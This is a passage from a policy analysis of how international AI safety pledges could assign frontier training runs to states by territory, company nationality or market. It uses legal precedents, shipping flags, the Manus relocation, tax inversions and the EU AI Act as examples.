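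The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as part of the same "networked cluster" if they are in the same place, if the connections between their separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network lets them perform workloads together. A cluster needs monitoring if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents or more memory than 16 H100s. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, and added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training.

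| | American rule | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| What joins the sites | Operating as a unified whole | Location, fast connections or joint work |
| Limit | About 758 H100s | 16 H100s, or their combined memory |
| Why it matters | The supplier may need a license for Chinese customers | The cluster needs monitoring |
| Which state the total belongs to | Not specified | Not specified |

INTELLECT-1 shows why the draft needs its last condition, which treats chips performing a workload together as one cluster. At its largest, the run used 112 H100s at 14 nodes, or eight per node. Each node was below the limit of 16, and the 25-gigabit condition might miss them because DiLoCo lets nodes cooperate over slow connections. Under the last condition, all 112 would count as one cluster.

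It is less clear whether the American definition would cover a tenant that rents from two unrelated companies and links the sites itself. The sites would share a workload, but the companies wouldn't run their facilities as a unified whole. The license requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, and a supplier to one site may not know about the other.

Both clauses count chips, but a pledge about frontier models has to count the computation used in a training run. Linked data centers might be training unrelated models, and poorly connected ones might be training the same model. A better test would be whether the sites contribute to the same set of parameters. This would cover synchronous training, DiLoCo and models split among participants, but not data centers that merely belong to the same company. It would also cover the attempts produced for reinforcement learning if it mentioned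 them explicitly.

A country hosting part of a run would still need someone to tell it about the other sites. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that each provider's records cover only its own services and that companies' own data centers are left out. Ansari also finds that the compute thresholds in European law and in a former American executive order relied on figures self-reported by developers. Some developers might split a run to stay below a threshold, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless providers share information.

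For an ordinary commercial run, the hosts could require the developer to declare the total FLOP and all the sites before any operator starts work. In the example, the operator in G would learn that its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP were part of a run five times as large, and G could compare the declaration with those filed in E and F. In an open run, only the organizer could make such a declaration, and it would have to update the list of sites as contributors joined and left.

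## What would a pledge based on company nationality cover, and what would it miss?

A nationality rule counts all of a developer's training runs toward its home state, so nobody has to divide a run among the states that host it. But states would have to agree on how to determine a company's nationality. It could depend on where the company is incorporated (legally registered), where its managers work, where its majority owners come from, or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

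### A Canadian company with Belgian owners

The best-known judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The company's founders registered it in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and four years later a new Spanish company bought the business at auction. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who held about 88% of the shares, according to a later United Nations estimate.

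The court had to decide which state could bring a claim against Spain on the company's behalf, a right called diplomatic protection. Under the traditional rule, this right belongs to the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office. The company met both conditions in Canada, where it also kept its accounts and had held board meetings for many years. The court therefore treated the company as Canadian and rejected Belgium's claim.

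The court acknowledged that some states protected a company registered under their law only if it was also managed from their territory, or if their own nationals held a large part of its shares. But it found that no such test had won general acceptance.

The judgment left open what should happen when a company has no real connection with the place where it is registered. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed an answer in articles it adopted on May 30, 2006, which the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) reproduces. According to the United Nations text of Article 9, a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated unless all of these conditions hold:

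- nationals of another state or states control the company;
- it has no substantial business in the state of incorporation;
- its seat of management and its financial control are both in one other state, which then becomes its state of nationality.

If a company is managed from one foreign state and financially controlled from another, it keeps the nationality of the state where it is registered. Under the article, every company therefore has exactly one nationality, which would be useful in a pledge.

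However, diplomatic protection is a right that a state may choose not to use, whereas a pledge creates a duty. A registered office can be "a mere sham", according to the commentary on Article 9. Such an office may be enough to decide which state can complain to Spain, but it is a poor reason to expect a state to test a frontier model.

The court also discussed wartime laws under which governments checked whether enemies controlled a company, regardless of where it was registered. It considered these laws a tool of economic warfare and drew no general rule from them. The American chip controls, which cover customers based on their ultimate parent company, have a somewhat similar purpose. States can write an ownership test into an AI pledge, but they couldn't argue that international law already requires one.

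### Is Google DeepMind British?

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has research teams in London and California. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company in the same corporate group. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, it belongs to a British holding company whose ultimate parent is Alphabet, Google's American owner. Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025.

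The British company earned £1.3 billion in 2024 by doing research for other companies in the group, which also employ its entire workforce. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy, an average of about 845 kilowatts. That could power roughly 600 H100s if it went to nothing else. At 40% utilization, those chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so any frontier training for the lab must happen elsewhere in the group or on rented chips.

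Under Article 9, this company would probably be British because it has a substantial business in Britain, even though Americans control it. It is American if nationality is determined by majority ownership or by where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The seat of management is harder to determine because it appears to have moved in 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in August. He became chairman and stayed in London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to California earlier in the year, took over Google's AI research and operations. A test based on management could have pointed to Britain in 2025 and the United States a year later, with no change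 in registration or ownership. Google is staying in London, though, and *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) announces a plan to buy an office building there.

Three hypothetical developers show how the tests can disagree in other ways:

- A Chinese group has a unit in Singapore with its own local managers. The group's headquarters are in Beijing, but American funds own 60% of its shares.
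- The government of the United Arab Emirates owns a lab in Abu Dhabi.
- An independent lab is incorporated in Canada. Its chief executive works in Paris, its head of research works in Toronto, and French investors own 55%.

| Test | DeepMind Technologies | Singapore unit | Abu Dhabi lab | Paris–Toronto lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Britain | Singapore | UAE | Canada |
| Seat of management | Probably the US since 2026 | Singapore | UAE | France or Canada |
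| Majority ownership | US, through Alphabet | US | UAE | France |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | US | China | UAE | France or Canada |

State-owned labs, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain and the one in Abu Dhabi, are the easiest to attribute to a state. But governments don't always own the projects they support. Epoch AI estimates that "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support to further national interests, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and finds that companies own most of them.

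Majority ownership is the worst test of a company's nationality. It would count the Singapore unit as American, even though the unit's American investors may have no say in what it trains. Shares also change hands, and in many companies no single country's investors hold a majority.

The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters is probably the best test for a pledge, because the managers there can give orders to every company in the group. If the headquarters is split between countries, as in the Paris–Toronto lab, the place of incorporation can break the tie. This reverses the order in Article 9, which starts with incorporation and considers management only in exceptional cases.

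### Ireland's two economies

National accounts already measure the same economy by place and by owner. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces on its territory, whoever owns the producers. Gross national income (GNI) is the income of its residents, so it leaves out profits that belong to foreign owners and includes what residents earn abroad. The difference is usually modest, but in Ireland it is very large because foreign multinationals produce so much there.

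The Central Statistics Office's *Main Aggregates, 2020-2025* (2026) contains these preliminary figures for 2025:

| Measure | Billion euros | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 | 8.0% |
| GNI | 430.0 | 0.9% |
| Modified GNI | 334.0 | 4.7% |

Ireland's economy was 40% larger when counted by where output was produced than by who earned the income. The Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts* (2026) attributes 50.4% of the economy's value added to sectors that multinationals dominate. According to the office's *Total Economy*, growth in the information and communications sector accounted for much of the extra output in the last quarter of 2025, but most of the added GDP left the country because foreign companies own so much of the sector.

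A country full of foreign developers' data centers would show a similar gap, with a lot of AI development under a territorial rule and perhaps none under a nationality rule. The comparison is inexact because GNI follows income, while an AI pledge is about who controls training. The wages of a foreign company's Irish employees count toward Irish GNI, but their work on a model would count for the company's home state.

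Ireland's statisticians publish modified GNI because GNI is also distorted. They subtract another €96.0 billion, mostly for depreciation on intellectual property and aircraft that multinationals hold in Ireland. The adjustment includes €16.3 billion of income from companies that moved their legal headquarters to Ireland while their owners stayed abroad. Counting by headquarters can therefore mislead too, if the headquarters are little more than an address. Statisticians can correct for this later, but a state that must test a model needs to know before training starts that the company is its own.

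Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have very little computing power even though they train some of the world's best models. A nationality rule therefore has to be based on the company that directs the training rather than the one that owns the chips.

### The case for starting at headquarters

Few companies train frontier models, and a government can deal with each one individually. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A regulator applying a territorial rule would have to find the two developers' training runs among the work of these clouds' many customers. Under a nationality rule, the US government could ask the developers about their runs directly, even before they had chosen a data center. An agreement based on nationality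 would also need fewer members to cover most frontier development, because fewer states are home to frontier developers than have training chips.

Decisions made at headquarters also apply to every research office. After Google merged its London and California labs in 2023, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that having researchers on two continents complicated decision-making. Google has since brought most of the leaders working on Gemini together in California. An American order to those leaders could stop work in both places, while a British order to DeepMind Technologies might not stop the California team.

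The parent company can even decide where a subsidiary's safety staff sit in the organization. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. People inside the company were concerned that the move would make the team less independent and less able to find dangers in new models. A British regulator that relied on this team might have little influence over such a decision.

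Another advantage is that a home state could build on existing company reporting. DeepMind's independently audited accounts already disclose its directors, ultimate parent, energy use and what it owes other companies in the group. A home state could require a similar statement listing every training run above 10^26 FLOP, including runs on foreign chips.

A company would find it hard to keep a run of that size out of its accounts. Finishing it in 90 days on 32,500 H100s would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. An auditor could see the payment but, like a cloud operator, would need technical records to tell whether it was for training.

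### What if the home state doesn't act?

A home state may put its developers' success first and treat a pledge as a formality. When only one state can act, others depend on it to do so, as Barcelona Traction shows. Canada sent Spain several diplomatic notes between 1948 and 1952 and proposed arbitration, but Spain didn't respond to the proposal. Canada eventually stopped intervening, and Belgium, which wanted to continue, had no right to do so.

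Defenders of the rule can cite the American and Chinese data-access laws that Richardson and colleagues describe, which cover data that companies hold abroad as well as at home. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets the government order communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over any data they control.

These laws are good evidence that a home state can act, but weaker evidence that it will, because governments wrote them to get information they wanted for themselves. A duty to test frontier models would burden a government's own industry, partly for the benefit of people in other countries. States could publish their test reports and let other parties review them. This would at least expose a government that did nothing, though it wouldn't give anyone else the power to stop the run.

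### Orders that cross borders

A home state can't send inspectors into a foreign data center without the host's consent. The CLOUD Act often makes inspections unnecessary because orders for data go to the company, whose employees can retrieve it over a network. A government could similarly order a developer to hand over training logs, delay a model's release or stop a training run, since the developer's engineers can usually stop a run remotely.

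This works less well if the government suspects that the company is lying. Richardson and colleagues suggest having data center operators keep records and help check what AI companies claim about their computing. If an American developer rents from an American operator in Thailand, the US government can demand records from both and compare them. If the operator is Thai, the US government needs Thailand's help to get the operator's records. In either case, it needs Thailand's help to count the chips on site.

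A subsidiary may also receive different orders from its parent's government and the government of the country where it works. Often it can follow both. If Britain requires one safety test and the United States requires another, for example, DeepMind can carry out both tests. The orders conflict when one government forbids what the other demands. Britain might order DeepMind to give a model's parameters to British testers while the United States prohibits Alphabet from sending the parameters abroad.

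The CLOUD Act provides a narrow way to resolve such conflicts. A provider can ask an American court to cancel or change an order for a foreign customer's data if obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. The court weighs the interests of both sides. An AI pledge could include a similar procedure and specify which state's decision applies until the conflict is resolved. The procedure would probably help allies more than rivals, which have less reason to trust each other's courts.

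Without an agreement, the host state has the advantage over anything it can physically seize. After the bankruptcy ruling, a Spanish receiver appointed new directors at Ebro, a Canadian-registered subsidiary of Barcelona Traction. Officials handling the bankruptcy later obtained rulings that canceled the shares held outside Spain and moved Ebro's head office from Toronto to Barcelona. Unlike a power company, which can't move its dams and cables abroad, an AI company can copy its model to another country before the host acts. The host could still seize chips and restrict the staff who remained.

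### Projects with several homes

International partnerships are common in AI infrastructure. Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of the 775 data center projects they studied involved a foreign government or company as owner, operator, sponsor or hardware supplier. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data center developers own part of some facilities that it counts under a single technology company.

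In most of these partnerships, the partners share a building or its financing while one developer controls the model, so they don't complicate a nationality rule. The rule is harder to apply when companies train a model together. Suppose developers from states B and E each own half of a joint venture incorporated in F, and both send engineers. An incorporation test points to F, which may have no part in the work. A majority-ownership test gives no answer, and a headquarters test points to both B and E because the venture has two parent companies.

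In international law, the 2006 articles let two states act together for a person who holds both nationalities, but assign a company to only one state. For an AI joint venture, shared responsibility seems safer. B and E could both have a duty to see that testing happens, and the partners could name one of them in advance to carry it out. The pledge would also have to specify what happens if the two governments disagree about the results. Requiring both to approve a release would prevent the developers from relying on the more lenient one.

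### Development outside the rule

Under a nationality rule, a country's pledge doesn't cover foreign developers that rent chips there or foreign models that its people use. If a developer's home state stays outside the agreement, the developer's training runs aren't attributed to any member, even if all its chips are in member states. A developer may also try to change its home state to a more convenient one. A territorial rule would still cover runs on members' territory, although the host states might not notice them.

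Some development may not belong to any company. If volunteers from many countries trained a frontier model without a company, a nationality rule would have to attribute each participant's work to that person's own state or count nobody. States could at least extend the rule to individuals who organize a training run, such as a researcher who directs one without setting up a company.

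## Can a developer change its state by moving its headquarters?

A developer can register a new parent company abroad within days. Whether its training runs are then attributed to another state depends on how the pledge defines a developer's home state. Under shipping law, owners can choose the state whose rules apply to their ships, and nearly seventy years of attempts to require a real connection between ship and state have mostly failed.

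### Flags of convenience

On the high seas, a ship is under the authority of the state where its owner registered it and whose flag it flies. Some states register only ships with local owners or crews. Others run open registries, which accept foreign owners for a fee, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". An owner who uses an open registry may get lower taxes, freedom to hire cheaper foreign crews and, at the worst registries, lax safety enforcement.

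*Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, covers both sides of this market. Its January 2026 figures are in deadweight tonnage, the weight a ship can carry. The shares below are of a world fleet of about 2.5 billion tonnes.

| Largest registries | Million tonnes | Share | Largest owners | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% | Greece | 397 | 16% |
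| Panama | 350 | 14% | China | 377 | 15% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 13% | Japan | 243 | 10% |

No country appears in both columns of the table. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag, according to the newspaper To Vima. If states likewise assigned each AI developer to the country where it is registered, a small country with no researchers could become responsible for a large share of frontier development.

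### What the law requires of a flag

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but Article 91 requires "a genuine link between the State and the ship." The convention doesn't define this link. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship, have qualified surveyors inspect it, make sure that its officers are competent, and investigate serious accidents.

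The idea of a genuine link owes much to the Nottebohm case, which concerned a person rather than a company. Friedrich Nottebohm was a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after the Second World War began, he obtained citizenship of Liechtenstein during a short visit, paying a fee in place of the usual years of residence. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy German and confiscated his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. In 1955 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim because he had no real attachment to Liechtenstein. The court left his citizenship in place but held that Guatemala could disregard it. Nottebohm had given up his German nationality, so no other state could bring the claim for him.

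A strict test can leave someone without any state, which would create a gap in an AI pledge. In 1970, the International Court of Justice declined to apply its Nottebohm reasoning to the Barcelona Traction company.

The leading case on ships is the 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case*. The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in the Caribbean, but had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea arrested it in 1997 and convicted the captain of customs offenses. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognize the ship's nationality because the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent (Quimbee, *The M/V “Saiga” (No. 2) (St. Vincent v. Guinea)*).

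The tribunal disagreed, holding that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't use a weak link to challenge a registration. The drafting history supported this. In 1956 the International Law Commission had proposed making recognition of a flag depend on the link, but governments left that out of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. A state that suspects neglect may report it to the flag state, which must investigate, but the reporting state may not treat the ship as stateless.

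Governments tried to define the link in the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986). It required the flag state or its nationals to take part in owning or crewing the ship, and the owner to have a representative in the country. To enter into force, the convention needed 40 states with a quarter of world tonnage, and it never came close. Tullio Treves, a judge of the tribunal, notes that most of the tribunal's early ship cases involved ships that had changed flags or had only modest connections with their flag state.

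The requirement had little effect because flag states that ignored it faced no consequences. States with large registries also had no reason to ratify a convention that would have lost them customers. Work on the problem continues, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes only voluntary guidelines on registration, meant partly to combat fraud.

### Inspection in port

Port states were more successful because they didn't have to settle which state a ship belonged to. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety standards, and other regions later made similar agreements. An inspector who finds serious defects can hold the ship until the owner repairs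 them, and every day of delay costs the owner money. Port states also apply the standards to ships from states that never ratified the conventions, so an owner can't avoid them by choosing such a flag.

The Paris authorities share their inspection results and rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain their ships. They typically inspect a ship they rate as high-risk about every six months, while a low-risk ship may go two or three years without an inspection. The rating depends partly on the flag's record, so a negligent registry's customers lose more time to inspections, which gives the registry a commercial reason to improve.

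Many open registries now perform well. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest have at most one negative mark each on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, but the criteria include port inspection records. Lloyd's List reports a worse result for Panama, which was on the Paris grey list in 2025 but on the white list of the equivalent Asia-Pacific agreement. Port inspections aren't the only reason for the improvement, since insurers and oil companies also check ships. Still, these registries improved while remaining open to foreign owners, so better safety didn't require a strong link between owner and flag.

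The method fails with ships that can avoid strict ports. UNCTAD found that "flag-hopping" and the shadow fleet of ships carrying sanctioned cargo both surged as sanctions and regulations tightened.

### Manus moves to Singapore

The best-documented relocation of an AI company is that of Manus, which makes an agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders set up a company in Beijing in 2022 and one in Singapore around 2023. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots*, a legal analysis, reconstructs what followed. Manus released its agent in March 2025, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On December 29, it announced that it was joining Meta in a deal that press reports valued at $2 billion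 to $2.5 billion.

In a one-line statement on April 27, 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

Meta and Manus complied, although both were outside China. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) cites people close to the company as saying that Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data from the period under Meta. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that it was operating under its original founders by early September. In October, its parent company completed a funding round of more than $500 million, led by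 Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. Manus had left China, but it now has prominent Chinese shareholders and may partly return.

China gave no reasons for blocking the acquisition, so lawyers have had to infer them. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, argues that regulators put substance over form: Chinese engineers had developed the technology, and the founders, data and commercial roots were still closely tied to China. Chambers notes that the order prohibited acquiring the "Manus project" rather than a Singaporean company's shares. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two Beijing affiliates remained active after the move.

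TechNode also treats core AI algorithms as restricted exports. Chambers disputes this, because the relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The only law the authorities have confirmed using is the one on security reviews of foreign investment. The case therefore shows that China can stop a sale after a company has moved, but not how strong the company's connection to China must be.

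The United States has also looked beyond a company's place of registration. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated it as Chinese and in 2024 ordered it to sell TikTok's American business or leave the market. In early 2026 the business passed to a joint venture in which American investors hold a majority and ByteDance less than 20%. Neither government would be likely to accept that a frontier developer had changed its nationality just because it had registered offshore.

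Both governments were asserting power over a company, which is more attractive than accepting a duty. China might claim that a developer in Singapore is Chinese when Meta wants to buy it, but call it Singaporean when its models have to be tested. A pledge could prevent this by requiring any state that blocks a developer's sale because of the developer's origin to count that developer's training runs as its own.

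HeyGen, which makes AI video software, left China before Manus did, moving from Shenzhen to Los Angeles. Such moves have since become harder. Lim and Loo (2026) report in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* that China's July 2026 rules introduced supervision over the whole life of an overseas investment, with closer checks expected in AI. Entrepreneurs told them that Singapore was still the best base for reaching foreign markets, but that founders there knew they had to follow Chinese law on the export of talent and data. China's securities regulator is also steering companies away from listing through offshore parents, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*.

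These cases are weak evidence about frontier developers, because Manus built its agent on other companies' models and HeyGen makes a specialized product. The companies with the largest training runs have so far stayed in their home countries.

### Moving for tax reasons

Corporate tax provides a longer record of headquarters moves. In *Relocation of headquarters and international taxation*, Johannes Voget (2011) compared 140 multinationals that had moved their headquarters abroad over about a decade with 1,943 that hadn't. Voget estimated that an extra 10 percentage points of home-country tax on profits brought back from abroad would raise the share of companies relocating by 2.2 percentage points. That would increase the number of moves by more than a third, but most companies would still stay. Companies move profits far more readily than headquarters. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*,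 Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate that multinationals shift 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens, usually by changing which subsidiary owns a patent or lends money to another.

Some headquarters moves also happen mostly on paper. In an inversion, an American company places itself under a foreign parent company while its managers stay where they are. When Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, bought an Irish-registered rival in 2015, it moved its legal headquarters to Dublin but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. A pledge based on legal headquarters would count Medtronic as Irish.

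American law contains something close to a genuine-link test. Since 2004, the United States has taxed a company that reorganizes under a new foreign parent as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the parent and the group has no substantial business in the parent's country. Under the current regulations, "substantial" means at least 25% of the group's employees, assets and income. This largely ended simple moves to places like Bermuda, but companies then merged with real foreign businesses so that the old shareholders' stake fell below 80%. In April 2016 the Treasury tightened the rules again, and two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan that would have made it an Irish company.

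The global minimum tax instead reduces the reward for moving. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax wherever they book their profits. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a tax haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven can collect the missing €10 million. If it doesn't, the parent company's state can, and if that state doesn't either, other states where the group operates can. Bermuda introduced a 15% corporate tax for large multinationals in 2025 because other governments could otherwise have collected the money.

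It is too early to know whether the rules will lead fewer companies to move their headquarters. The rules also now include an exception based on nationality. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the top-up taxes that foreign governments charge on profits earned outside their borders, but not from a host country's own minimum tax. This gives multinationals a new reason to have an American parent. An AI pledge with lighter duties for one country's developers would likewise give developers a reason to have a parent company there.

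### A genuine link for an AI developer

The Saiga judgment suggests what a link should be for. It should identify a state that can carry out the duties in the pledge. By that standard, some possible links are much better than others:

- **Management** is the most relevant, because the people who approve a training run can also stop it. But a handful of executives can move in a week.
- **Research staff** are harder to move. A test should count them by where they work, since another company in the group may employ them, as at DeepMind. Pay is a better measure than headcount, which could give a large office of data labelers too much weight.
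- **Computing power** says little about nationality when developers rent it. Including it would also bring the territorial rule in through the back door.
- **Revenue** would do the same for the market rule.
- **The origin of the technology** mattered in the Manus case, but a company can never change where it began. It could justify a waiting period, but not a permanent tie.

A pledge could assign a developer to a new home state once three conditions have held for 12 months in a row. First, the executives who can stop a frontier training run work mainly in the new state. Second, more of the pay for research on frontier models goes to people there than to people in the old home state. Third, the new state has accepted responsibility for the developer in writing and can legally demand the training records. Until then the old home state remains responsible, so a developer that fails the test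 still has a home state, unlike Nottebohm.

Suppose a lab in state B with 500 researchers registers a new parent company on an island, where it employs two directors and a lawyer. A second lab moves its chief executive, head of research and 300 of its 500 researchers from B to state N, while 120 stay in B and the rest work elsewhere. For simplicity, all researchers earn the same. The last column applies the test to Manus on the day of the Chinese order, as if it trained frontier models.

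| | Shell company | Real relocation | Manus, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | B | N | Singapore |
| Research pay, new state against old | 0% against 100% | 60% against 24% | Probably mostly outside China |
| New state accepts the duty | Perhaps | Yes | No such pledge existed |
| Time since the move | Irrelevant | 12 months | Under a year |
| Responsible state | B | N | China |

Manus would still have counted as Chinese because of the waiting period. If it had stayed in Singapore for a few more months and Singapore had accepted responsibility, it would have counted as Singaporean, even though China could still undo its sale. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Chambers, reported that Chinese officials had also advised two Manus executives not to leave China. China's Commerce Ministry said it was unaware of the matter. A test based on workplaces can't detect that kind of influence.

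During the waiting period, the old home state is still responsible for a company that is leaving. It could protect itself by demanding the training records and any overdue tests before the managers leave. The arrangement fails if the new state never joins the pledge, because the old state would then stay formally responsible for people it can no longer give orders to.

### Ships have to come to port

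A ship earns money by carrying goods into ports, so a strict port state can inspect it on every visit. But a developer can train a model once, copy the parameters to a country with light rules and serve customers over the internet from there. The closest equivalent to a port call is the training run, when states hosting the data centers could inspect every large tenant, whatever its nationality, as ports do with ships. They would have to do so before the developer copied the model abroad. States can also set conditions on access to their customers.

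Relocation would also be harder for a large AI developer than the shipping record suggests. An owner can change a ship's flag without changing its crew or route, but a frontier lab would have to persuade hundreds of researchers to move their families and obtain visas, and it would still need investors and chips. American chip controls would make it harder for a developer that moved its headquarters to China to obtain or rent advanced American chips, but they might also lead a Chinese developer to leave the country to escape the restriction.

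Governments could examine every frontier developer's ties in detail, which they can't do for the owners of the roughly 116,000 merchant ships that UNCTAD counts. But they would need to make fewer mistakes with developers, because a dangerous model could do harm in many countries at once, while a badly maintained ship endangers its crew and the coast it passes. The hardest case would be a small lab with a very capable model, because it could leave before its home state had finished arranging the first test. Manus, a developer of that size, moved its core team within months of releasing its product.

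## What would a pledge based on where models are used cover, and what would it miss?

A market rule applies wherever the chips are and whatever the company's nationality, so a developer can't escape it by renting servers in Thailand or moving its managers to Singapore. The developer can avoid the rule only by no longer serving the state that made the pledge. But the rule has to define what counts as being in a state's market, and it may not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself.

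### Offer, use, output and share

The simplest version attributes a model to every state where the developer offers it, even if nobody there signs up. A second version counts the models that people in the state actually use, including those they reach through a foreign account. A third counts the models whose output reaches the state. If a consultancy in state B uses a model to write a report for a client in state C, the model counts for C, even though nobody there has used it. The fourth divides responsibility for each model among states in proportion to how much they use it.

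| Version | The model counts for C if | Closest relative | What C has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The developer makes it available in C | Product regulation | Whether it is on offer |
| Use | People or firms in C use it | Product regulation that also covers private imports | Where users really are |
| Output | Its results are used in C | Consumption accounting, which traces inputs through supply chains | Which model helped make an imported product |
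| Share | C accounts for part of its use, and only for that part | Consumption accounting, which divides a total | Usage in every state |

States can regulate the same product without dividing anything between them. One state can require crash tests before a car goes on sale, however few cars its residents buy, and its neighbor can require the same test.

The share version divides the duty, but the portions can become too small to act on. Suppose 100 states use a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One state accounts for 20% of its use, nine account for 4% each, and the other 90 split the remaining 44% equally. Assume proper safety testing takes 10,000 hours of expert work at $200 an hour.

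| | Largest user | Each of nine medium users | Each of 90 small users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 20% | 4% | 0.49% |
| Training FLOP | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Testing | 2,000 hours | 400 hours | 49 hours |
| Cost | $400,000 | $80,000 | about $9,800 |

If the pledges apply only above 10^26 FLOP, no state has a duty, not even the largest user. Dropping the threshold doesn't help much. Each of the 90 small states would have to do 49 hours of testing, little more than one expert's working week, which may not be enough even to arrange secure access to the model. Each could reasonably think that skipping its part would make no difference, although together they are responsible for 44% of the testing. The shares also become known only after the model is released, when the tests should already be finished.

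Usage shares are better suited to dividing the cost of testing than to defining the duty. One competent body could carry out all the tests, and a small state would contribute about $9,800. The most practical basis for the duty is where a model is offered. Tracing output would be unworkable for most purposes because text and code from a popular model end up in products everywhere.

### How the EU AI Act defines its market

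The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main working example of a market rule. Under Article 2 of the Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has duties there regardless of where the company is based or where the model was trained.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can do this through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model.

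The Act also has a rule based on where output is used, but it applies only to AI systems, which combine a model with other software. A foreign company whose system produces output for use in the EU can fall under the Act without offering the system there. The developer's duties for the model itself still depend on whether it is placed on the EU market.

These duties come in two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The developer must document the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative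 in the EU whom regulators can contact.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could do serious damage across the EU market. Its developer must also evaluate the model, test it against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies that modify someone else's model face a separate compute threshold.

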